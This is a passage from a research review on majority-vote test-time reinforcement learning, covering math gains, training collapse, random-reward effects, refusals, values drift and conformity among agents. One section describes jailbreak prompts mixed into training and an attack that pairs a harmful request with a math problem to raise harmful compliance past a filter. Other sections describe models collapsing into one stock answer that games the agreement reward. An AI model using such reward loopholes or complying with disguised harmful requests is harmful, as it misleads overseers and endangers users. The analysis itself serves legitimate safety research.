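The mathematics gains range from 5 to 40 percentage points, while the changes on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, range from −1.4 to 4.9. The weak GPQA results are roughly what one would expect if small models' majorities on such questions are wrong as often as Bahuguna found. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there amounts to about eight problems.

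Six more models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, improved in 17 of 18 tests on the three mathematics benchmarks. One of them, a reasoning model that had already been through expensive post-training, still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 using the test's answer key, and TTRL came close to the same result without it.

### Gains larger than the vote

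If each question were a closed population, accuracy could rise only to that of the initial vote. Zuo and colleagues report that it goes well past this. He and colleagues checked the claim with votes of up to 1,024 samples. The initial vote was right 37.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B model. After TTRL, a single response was right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores are those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.)

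Zuo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call a "lucky hit", is that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce the correct reward. A wrong response should get a reward of 0, and it does as long as its answer differs from the pseudo-label. In the early votes on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were the same as an answer key would have given.

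Reward accuracy as high as that 92% doesn't guarantee that training moves the model the right way. Suppose the correct answer has a share of 5%, a wrong answer leads with 17%, and the other 78% is scattered over many more mistakes. The vote picks the leading wrong answer. The 78% rightly get a reward of 0, so most rewards are accurate, but every positive reward goes to the leading wrong answer, and the update reinforces it.

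The correct answer loses share slowly, though, so the explanation is partly right. By the replicator equation, the correct answer in this example, whose reward is 0.17 below the average, loses share at a rate of 0.05 × 0.17, or 0.0085. If it had been the leader with 17%, it would have gained share at a rate of 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.14, about 17 times as fast. A model with scattered errors can therefore improve on average even if the majority answer is wrong on most questions, because it had little accuracy to lose on those questions. This advantage fades as the leading wrong answers gain share and the errors stop being scattered.

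The other explanation for the gains is the feedback from voting again at every step. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this by collecting Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers once, before training, and keeping them fixed. The model trained on these fixed answers did about as well on other contests as one that kept voting, and its training was more stable. So the gains don't seem to require fresh votes, at least on questions outside the training set.

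Part of the improvement probably came simply from the model learning to state its answer and stop. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one, the opposite of what we would expect if the mathematics were the obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. Much of what the model learned may have been this habit, which would carry over from questions where the majority vote was right to questions where too few responses had finished for the right answer to win. That would raise the model's accuracy above that of its initial vote.

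Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test questions but found smaller gains. They compared majority votes over 32 responses before and after training, and describe the improvement as limited but noticeable. Different prompts or response limits could explain the gap between the two studies, since anything that handicaps the untrained model also lowers the baseline accuracy of its vote. But neither study isolates the effects of these differences.

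### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger sets of questions and tested it on three contests that were not in the training sets. With 12,000 problems from MATH, or 919 from older AIME contests, majority-vote training at its best matched training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with the answer key, and then fell sharply. The MATH run also collapsed when they continued it beyond two passes through the problems.

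The problem was not visible in the rewards. Just as accuracy fell, agreement among responses and KL divergence from the original model both jumped. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward because its responses always agree.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B on the DAPO problems, with 8 responses per vote. Training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the answer key early on, but then agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, the number of responses, the KL penalty and the number of updates made from each batch. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per vote and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer.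 A KL penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Making 64 small updates from each batch instead of one caused collapse within 20 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

They explain collapse by their convergence theorem, since sharpening a wrong preference increases the error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper that also reports collapse under majority voting, gives much the same explanation. But the theorem assumes that each question's majority answer never changes. Suppose the initial vote is right on 60 of 100 questions, and single responses are right 45% of the time. Under the theorem, accuracy across all 100 questions rises to 60% and stays there. The model locks in wrong answers to the other 40 questions, but this can't reduce its accuracy on the 60.

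Yet in one comparison he and colleagues ran, all seven models collapsed, which they define as fewer than 1% of a model's rewards matching those from an answer key. If correct majorities had stayed locked in, far more of the rewards would have matched. Correct majorities must therefore have turned into wrong ones, which the theorem assumes cannot happen.

The timing also counts against an explanation based on repeated votes on the same question. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so one pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 steps. If the program went through the questions without repetition, as such programs normally do, accuracy peaked and began to fall before the model had seen any question twice, and so before any question had gone through a second generation of conformist transmission. On the same assumption, this is also true of the fastest collapses that He and colleagues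 reported, since a pass at 64 questions per step takes about 270 steps.

The trait that spread was presumably a habit shared across many questions. Suppose 64 responses to a very hard problem give 50 different answers, and the vote rewards 0 because it happens to be the most common, with six votes. On another hard problem, attempts at a solution again give scattered answers, while guesses made without solving it again agree on 0. Each update then makes "answer 0" a little more common everywhere, including on questions that the model used to get right. In the Price equation, correct answers become less common through the transmission term, as interference from other questions. None of these studies tested this mechanism directly, but it would explain why models collapse earlier on harder problems. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model trained for three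 passes without collapsing.

Wrong pseudo-labels do contribute to the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ordinary majority-vote training with a version that uses an answer key to drop every question whose pseudo-label is wrong. The ordinary version improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the filtered version stayed stable. In the ordinary version, pseudo-label accuracy was already declining before the model's performance fell sharply, which again conflicts with the idea that majority answers never change during training.

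Freezing the pseudo-labels breaks this loop but doesn't always prevent collapse. He et al. drew 8 responses to each of 1,024 questions, took the majority votes once, and then made 1,024 updates from that single batch. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three test contests fell to zero. Shafayat et al. froze only the labels and kept drawing new responses, which is probably why their model didn't collapse.

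When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards, performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty than with two other rewards for confidence. Rewarding a response's total probability led the model to write very short responses, because multiplying fewer token probabilities gives a larger product. Rewarding low entropy per token led it to pad its responses with repetition.

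### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues then varied the number of DAPO questions and kept everything else fixed, including the 600 steps of 32 questions each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions held in all three random selections of questions. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was stable too, and it also raised scores on AIME.

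Each run contains 19,200 votes in total, so the number of votes per question differs enormously.

| Questions | Votes per question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | about 38 | collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | collapse |

With 32 questions, the model quickly reached near-perfect agreement, a nearly complete case of conformist transmission, but this did little harm. The order would be reversed if repeated voting on the same question were the main danger.

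He and colleagues think that a small set lets the model memorize isolated answers without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 questions it was about twice that. Shafayat and colleagues explain the stability they saw on the 30 AIME problems differently. Unanimous questions produce no updates, and a small set soon has no disagreement left, while a large one keeps providing questions on which agreement can still increase.

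The two explanations are compatible but have different practical implications. If memorization protects the model, training on a small set is safe for any number of steps. If the lack of further updates protects it, 600 steps on 32 questions amount to a much shorter run, and a fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would count only the steps that changed the model.

Most published successes with TTRL therefore come from favorable conditions. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 83. MATH-500 is just below the size at which He and colleagues always saw collapse, and Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes over it.

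### Learning from wrong majorities

To see what happens to single questions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 updates each. The model's greedy answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse during training on only 3 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave, whether or not it was correct.

The reward in this experiment was a measure of confidence, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which favors low entropy. It did not come from a vote. The result looks like conformist transmission in a closed population, and it supports the general claim about sharpening. Better evidence on majority voting comes from the four problems that He and colleagues tracked with 1,024-sample votes, on which the leading answer never changed.

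They next chose six problems on which the most rewarded response was usually wrong, trained on each separately with the same confidence reward, and tested the model on two other problems. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. The result is striking, but the choice of test problems weakens it. Both were among the three whose answers had changed in the first experiment, and both had changed in the right direction. The model was already known to solve them after a little sharpening, so the result is weak evidence about a typical unsolved problem.

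In another experiment, which did use votes, He and colleagues selected 32 problems from DAPO on which a wrong answer had won the untrained model's 64-sample vote with more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model with ordinary 8-sample votes. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes were right by chance. After 100 steps none were, and agreement on the wrong answers kept growing, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

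The same run entrenched errors on 32 questions and improved the answers to others. The conformist formula predicts the entrenched errors but does not cover the improvement. The comparison with culture does little to explain it either, since a village that settles on the wrong planting date does not get better at fishing as a result. Perhaps the wrong solutions still contained useful habits, such as working step by step and finishing with a clearly marked answer. It's also possible that almost any reward would have had this effect, but the experiment did not include a run with random rewards to test that.

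### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave models random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The survey also reports that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

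A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the model or the optimizer. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.10 stops gaining at 0.12, whereas a token at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel, but the limit leaves a drift toward tokens that were already probable. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well for it, and the drift would strengthen that tendency.

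The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and the gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with, since some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mostly changes the model's entropy and provides no useful signal.

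*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that clipping alone does not easily explain. Several models, including an OLMo-2 model, were trained with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the random tokens, even though the optimizer and rewards were the same. The paper's explanation is that the instruction elicits useful behavior, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

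These results make the TTRL figures less impressive, especially the rise from 46.7% to 83.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, because random rewards also worked with that model and benchmark. Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the vote, but we can't calculate how much by simply subtracting the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The two studies used different set-ups, and even correct rewards produced a smaller gain in the random-reward study than voting did for Zuo and colleagues.

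Other results are harder to explain away. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, while random rewards did little for Llama models. Lin and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, and accuracy rose from 6.4% to 15.6%. That is only about three more problems out of 30, but the model cannot have memorized them because the contest was held after its release. The vote does seem to carry information of its own, and a control run with random rewards would show how much.

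### What happened to individual problems

Average accuracy doesn't show which answers a model stopped giving as its accuracy rose. Losing a minority answer usually does little harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the answers of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 by how often each appeared in 64 samples. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of false rewards. Correct answers in this middle range are most at risk from conformist training.

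Lin and colleagues tracked every problem while training three models with TTRL: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Their main percentages pool the results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The models solved 44.5% of the problems at the start and still solved them at the end. They newly learned 0.7% and got markedly worse on 21.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains from TTRL are largely an illusion and that the damage is 31 times as large as the learning.

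This damage is uneven across the three models. On MATH-500, Llama got worse on 53.8% of the problems (269), Qwen2.5 on 13.8% (69) and Qwen3 on 0.8% (4). The pooled total is about 343 problems, so almost four fifths of the reported damage comes from one small model, Llama, on one benchmark.

The definitions also favor the conclusion. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more. One that goes from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", which Lin and colleagues describe as no significant change. To count as degraded, a problem needs to start at 50% or more and lose just over 20 points, so a fall from 90% to 65% qualifies. (The same fall also meets the definition of "stable always right", although the categories are supposed to be mutually exclusive.)

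These categories can hide much of a model's improvement, as they do for Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 19.3% to 57.6%. Yet Lin and colleagues count 74.4% of its MATH-500 problems as solved from the start, meaning an initial accuracy of at least 70%. Those problems alone would contribute at least 52.1 points to the starting accuracy of 52.9%, leaving less than one point for all the others. The most likely explanation for this mismatch is that "initial" accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, by which time the model may already have improved a lot. Accuracy may instead refer to the vote rather than to single responses, since the appendix mentions pseudo-label accuracy. A problem on which 40% of responses were correct could then already count as solved.

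The pooled figure of 0.7% also hides some real learning. It amounts to about 11 problems, 6 of them on MATH-500, which leaves 5 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B apparently learned all 5, which would be a sixth of that contest's 30 problems.

A more serious problem is that the Llama results conflict. Lin and colleagues report the average change in accuracy for each category of problem, and for Llama's degraded problems it was −63 points. Averaged over the whole benchmark, that drop alone lowers accuracy by 34 points, and the other categories bring the total change to about −36. But in their main results, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rises from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives a change of −9 points, against a reported gain of 4. Lin and colleagues say that improvement on already-solved problems masks the damage, but for Llama only 2.8% of the problems are in that group, far too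 few to offset the drop.

The figures could be reconciled if the 52.1% came from the peak of a run that later collapsed. Other details also suggest a collapse. Llama stayed reliably right on 24.1% of the AMC problems but on only 2.8% of those in MATH-500, although MATH-500 is much easier for it. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over MATH-500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues, who got the same model to 61.6%. Lin and colleagues also split each batch of 8 questions into single-question updates, a milder version of the setting that He and colleagues found least stable. Many of the 269 problems seem to have been lost in one general collapse.

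### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues interpret the losses differently. In their account, a correct answer and a plausible wrong one compete in the early votes. Each time the wrong answer wins, training makes the correct one less likely, until it is sampled too rarely to recover. They call the early period in which the correct answer can still win the "extinction window".

To detect this window, they track the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rises while the votes are contested, then drops as the model settles on its answers, and accuracy begins to fall only after that drop. The window covers roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and is shorter on AIME. For Llama on MATH-500, among the problems that ended with a wrong majority answer, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none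 in the final third.

Some of that decline is a selection effect, because a curve drawn only from problems that ended up wrong has to finish low. The high starting point and the timing are the informative parts. They fit the competition between close rivals that Hwang and colleagues analyzed, in which chance determines the outcome early and reinforcement makes it permanent.

However, the account does not explain the degraded problems well. By definition, the correct answer to each one started with at least half the responses, so it was usually ahead, and conformist transmission should have carried most of these answers to 100%. Bad luck in close votes cannot plausibly explain the loss of more than half a benchmark, but interference from other questions can. The extinction window better describes correct answers that start as minorities or in a near tie.

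Lin and colleagues' counts roughly show how often such minorities succeed. Llama learned one of the 183 MATH-500 problems on which it began below 15% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 learned three of 104. Both counts are low, as the conformist formula predicts, though they would be somewhat higher without the head start that the first three checkpoints give to quick learners.

Lin and colleagues first define the match rate as the fraction of problems whose majority answer is correct, but later as the fraction of responses that agree with the majority answer. After a complete collapse, the match rate would be near 0 by the first definition and exactly 1 by the second. Their rule that a wrong answer becomes locked in once its match rate passes one half makes sense only under the second definition. When there are more than two answers, the rule is also stricter than necessary, because a wrong answer given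 in 40% of responses can already win nearly every vote.

### Which models benefit

The studies agree that the starting model matters more than the details of the algorithm, but they report different effects of model size. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gain more. The average improvement of the Qwen2.5 base models rose from 14.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 18.7 points at 32 billion. He and colleagues found that larger models collapse sooner. Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. These findings can both be true, since one study measures how much models improve on small test sets and the other measures how long they last on a large one before collapsing.

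Earlier training makes a clearer difference. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried majority-vote training with 1,024 questions in mathematics and science. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Llama models did not benefit. Zuo and colleagues did improve Llama models, but they trained and tested on the same small benchmarks.

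Rahman and colleagues then took the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and had it imitate worked solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority-vote training now improved it. The same mathematics followed by imitation of bare final solutions did not help, so the reasoning was essential. Variety of answers was not essential, since Llama's responses had been more varied than Qwen's before this extra training and its results were worse. Many of its correct answers had come with reasoning that didn't support them. Preserving minority answers doesn't help if nothing in the model's reasoning makes the right ones more likely.

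They also measured how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. For a chosen fraction of questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common mistake, which is what a wrong majority vote would supply. These labels stayed fixed during training. Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse at 50%. A Qwen model can apparently tolerate many wrong majority answers as long as the errors do not spread to more questions, which fits the stability Shafayat and colleagues found with frozen labels.

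It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, most have 8 billion or fewer, and nearly all the questions are mathematics problems with short answers. Frontier models already solve most such problems, so their majority votes would usually be right and training on them would add little. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of Lin and colleagues' three models, suffered almost no damage on MATH-500, which is encouraging. But frontier developers would want to train without an answer key on problems their models find hard, and the smaller models collapsed sooner when the problems were hard for them.

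To find out without extrapolating, He and colleagues suggest running majority-vote training on the model in question and recording the step at which it collapses. Across seven models trained with deliberately unstable settings, collapse took between 14 and 195 steps, and the models that lasted longest also gained most from training with an answer key. The test needs no correct answers and used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training. It requires access to a model's weights, so only the developers of closed frontier models can run it on them.

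## Evidence on refusals, opinions and values

The question of whether voting should be mandatory has no answer key, and whether a model should help with a risky request depends on what its developer and users want from it. Majority-vote training treats such questions the way it treats arithmetic, by counting the model's responses and rewarding those that match the most common one. If 35% of a model's responses to an arithmetic problem are wrong, losing them is an improvement, but losing the 35% that take the less common side on mandatory voting removes variation that may have been worth keeping, and accuracy scores can't measure that loss.

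### Grouping responses so that a program can count them

A program can easily check whether two responses both end in $108, but it is hard to check whether two paragraphs make the same argument. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a model to judge answers about images. It avoids this problem by using majority votes for questions with short, fixed answers, and it drops any question on which fewer than five responses are identical.

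*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the vote to open-ended text. The method draws 64 responses and passes each through an embedding model, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm groups the responses, and the program keeps only the largest group. It scores each remaining response by its average similarity to the others in the group. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring one the loser.

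The smaller groups therefore play no part in training. Even the loser comes from the largest group, so it is usually an odd expression of the majority's view rather than a different view. Jiang and colleagues regard the smaller groups as outliers, which is sensible for the tasks they tested, translation and summarization, because a response unlike all the others is probably a mistake. The method raised Qwen-7B's score on German-to-English translation from 16.4 to 20.2 on a standard measure of word overlap. But on a question of values, an outlier may just be an opinion that few of the samples share.

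The way responses are grouped can also decide which position wins. Suppose that 64 responses on mandatory voting include 30 against it, 20 for it because voting is a civic duty, and 14 for it because it would raise turnout. Mandatory voting wins by 34 to 30 if the program groups responses by conclusion, but the 30 responses against it win if the program groups them by argument. The same samples could therefore train the model toward either position. In mathematics, this kind of vote splitting helps the correct answer because mistakes are scattered across different wrong answers, but here nobody can say which outcome is wrong. An embedding model might also put all 64 responses in one group, since texts for and against mandatory voting share most of their vocabulary. The vote would then reward typical wording, whichever side a response takes.

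### Refusals and harmful compliance

The most direct evidence about conduct concerns refusals. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on AMC mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, with about six requests for every ten problems. The requests came from three public collections of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's training to refuse. The researchers trained five chat models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using 64 responses per vote and no KL penalty. Before and after 250 updates, they tested each model on other prompts from the same collection, and a separate safety model judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that drew a harmful response.

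| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Training on mathematics alone had little effect. The percentages moved by three points or less in 13 of 15 cases.

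Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behavior dominates at the start. This fits the twelve cases in which fewer than half of the responses were harmful at first, because the harmful share fell in eleven and stayed at 1% in the other. It fits the remaining three cases less well. Harmful responses were a large majority at the start in all three, but they increased only for Qwen2.5-1.5B, barely changed for Llama-3-8B and disappeared for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

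Part of the reason is that the program takes the last token of a response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so they share a label, while harmful responses end in many different ways and are spread across many labels. If 74% of the responses to a prompt comply, with no ending more common than 3%, and 26% refuse, most of them with the same ending, then the refusal ending is the most common label and nearly all the harmful responses get a reward of 0. Khattar and colleagues give this as the reason refusals grow more strongly than compliance, and it could also explain what happened to Qwen2.5-0.5B. (The 74% in the table is an average over prompts, so the split on any one prompt may have been different.) TTRL therefore reinforces the most common label, which may belong to the less common behavior.

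Some preliminary runs complicate this. The program gave the same blank label to every response without a number, so refusals and harmful answers should often have counted as the same answer. Yet refusals increased even more strongly, though not for every model and collection. Harmful answers may contain numbers more often than refusals do, because instructions tend to come as numbered steps, so their votes may still have been split among different labels. Khattar and colleagues leave the question open.

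Accuracy on the AMC mathematics problems was 1.5 to 14 points lower in all 15 mixed runs than after TTRL on mathematics alone, even though the researchers extended the mixed runs to 350 updates so that the models would see as much mathematics. Differences of two or three points may be noise, since the baseline for Llama-3-8B is 14.0% in one comparison and 11.0% in another. The researchers call the lower accuracy a "reasoning tax" and suggest that a model becomes worse at reasoning as it becomes safer. But accuracy was also lower in runs where harmful responses increased, so safety can't be the whole explanation.

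A simpler explanation, based on the training logs, is that a habit of giving stock replies may have spread from some questions to others. In the logs, models reused stock sentences across many problems, and Llama-3.2-1B often wrote that a problem was a classic whose answer is 0. Such a habit would also explain the collapses on large sets of mathematics problems. It casts doubt on some of the safety gains too, because a model that gives a stock reply to everything is harmless. In the runs that reduced Llama-3.2-1B's harmful responses to 0% and 1%, its mathematics accuracy fell from 6.2% before any training to 1.2%. This doubt applies less to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which still improved at mathematics.

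Adding 50 ordinary instructions instead of the jailbreaks also made harmful responses more common in all five models, by 2 to 16 points, and mathematics accuracy again fell short of the baseline. Khattar and colleagues think that rewards for following ordinary instructions made the models more willing to follow any instruction. These runs included no votes on harmful requests, so the change is interference from other questions rather than conformity on those requests.

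An attacker can exploit such interference. The researchers combined a harmful request and a mathematics problem in one prompt, so that a response could earn a reward through the mathematical answer. Llama-3-8B then gave harmful responses to 45% of the prompts in a collection it had almost always refused before. A filter that gave no reward when the winning label wasn't a number failed against these combined prompts. But when the harmful requests came separately, the filter prevented both the rise in refusals and the drop in mathematics performance for Qwen2.5-0.5B. This result is the study's best evidence that votes on the harmful requests caused the changes, though it comes from one model.

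### Traits that grow by imitation, without a vote

A model can lose variety without any voting. In iterated learning, which researchers in cultural evolution use to explain features of language, each learner learns from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. The chain drifts toward whatever the learners were already inclined to believe, even if the first examples supported something else, whereas pure conformity leaves a population with whatever was most common at the start.

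Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that learners share a prior and each choose the most probable hypothesis given that prior and the examples. After enough generations, the chain settles on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Choosing the most probable hypothesis removes the alternatives. If learners instead sampled hypotheses according to their probability, the chain would reproduce the prior, including its less probable hypotheses.

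The experiments used models of that time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. In one, models had to work out which objects switch on a light, and a sentence in the prompt made them more likely to guess that a screen does not switch it on. The weights never changed, and each generation learned only from examples in its prompt. Claude 3 Haiku ended with the favored guess about the screen in 90% of runs, but its final rules explained only 6.4 of the original 8 examples on average. When a program checked each generation's rule against those examples, the final rules explained 7.5 on average, and the favored guess still appeared in 90% of runs. The check improved accuracy but did not reduce the bias, because the examples fitted either guess. A value could plausibly spread in a similar way through a model trained with good checks on its mathematics.

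Two studies from 2026 retrained models to imitate samples of their own text, again without a vote, and tracked how the language changed. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) followed five small models for eleven generations, including the originals, with 3,000 texts per generation. These are the changes in GPT-2, the smallest model.

| More frequent | Change | Less frequent | Change |
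|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | +126% | Exclamation marks | −99% |
| Regular past tenses | +80% | Question marks | −92% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% | Passives | −56% |
| Em-dashes | +29% | Subjunctives | −53% |
| Conjunctions that open a sentence | +19% | Irregular past tenses | −52% |

Liu argues that structures requiring more nested grammar disappear faster. Across all five models, nesting depth predicted the rate of loss better (rank correlation 0.54) than rarity did (0.23). In GPT-2 alone, the relation was weak enough to be due to chance, and the exclamation mark, which requires no grammar, had the biggest loss.

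Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models in English, German and Turkish. They restarted from the original model each time, so only the text carried changes forward. Regular forms again replaced irregular ones. Rare constructions disappeared first, so frequency mattered more than in Liu's results. The difference could come from the measures, the model size or the restarts.

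Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently English sentences with similar meanings take similar forms. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Keeping the 70% of each generation's text that did best on tasks such as answering questions from the passage sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not. This again suggests that evidence from outside the loop matters more than using less text.

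These studies test grammar rather than values, but they provide a baseline. If majority-vote training made a model's opinions more uniform, one could attribute to the vote only the part of that increase that plain imitation would not have produced.

### Minority preferences in preference training

Chat models also learn from human votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the predicted reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a pair in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy with the highest expected reward gives the more popular response every time.

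A KL penalty prevents this but doesn't reproduce the 51–49 split. In the standard model of such comparisons, the two rewards differ by ln(51/49), so the ideal update multiplies the reference model's odds by (51/49)^(1/β). If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the more popular one ends up with 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference model already gives the more popular response 90% of the time, that response ends up with 90.4% at β = 1, much closer to the reference model's 90% than to people's 51%. Xiao and colleagues call the near-complete loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

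The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, which in theory makes the best policy match people's preferences exactly. An adapted version reduced the mismatch by 29% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Whether matching is desirable depends on the question. It seems fair for recommending tea or coffee. But if 10% of raters preferred a response that helped a poisoner, a model that matched their preferences would give that response 10% of the time, which nobody would want.

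RLHF votes, unlike those in majority-vote training, contain information about what people want. When a model votes on its own answers to a value question, a 51–49 split may reflect only the mix of text it was trained on.

### Groups of agents that follow a majority

Language models can also conform in the everyday sense, by reading what others think and agreeing. The experiments on this don't train the models, so they are a comparison and not direct evidence about majority-vote training.

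De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each of 50 agents one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everybody else's opinion and asked it to choose. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached agreement, and groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing opinion A followed the curve

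½[tanh(s·m) + 1],

where m is A's share minus B's share and s is the strength of the majority's pull. (They write β for s, which here is the weight of the KL penalty.)

At an even split, the chance of choosing A rises s times as fast as A's share. The equivalent figure is about 6.4 for a 64-sample vote and 1 for unbiased copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's s stayed above 3.5 even in groups of 1,000, so these agents were conformist in the strict sense, though less so than TTRL. For most models, s fell as groups grew, whereas a vote becomes more decisive with more samples. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that the study has since appeared in *Science Advances* and quotes De Marzo's caution that the set-up has no memory, stakes or correct answer.

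Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used questions with correct answers, such as which of two colors matches a third. Models that answered almost perfectly alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that others had given it. The effect dropped sharply when 20% of the others were right, and almost vanished at 50%. A majority vote, by contrast, selects the majority's answer regardless of how large the minority is.

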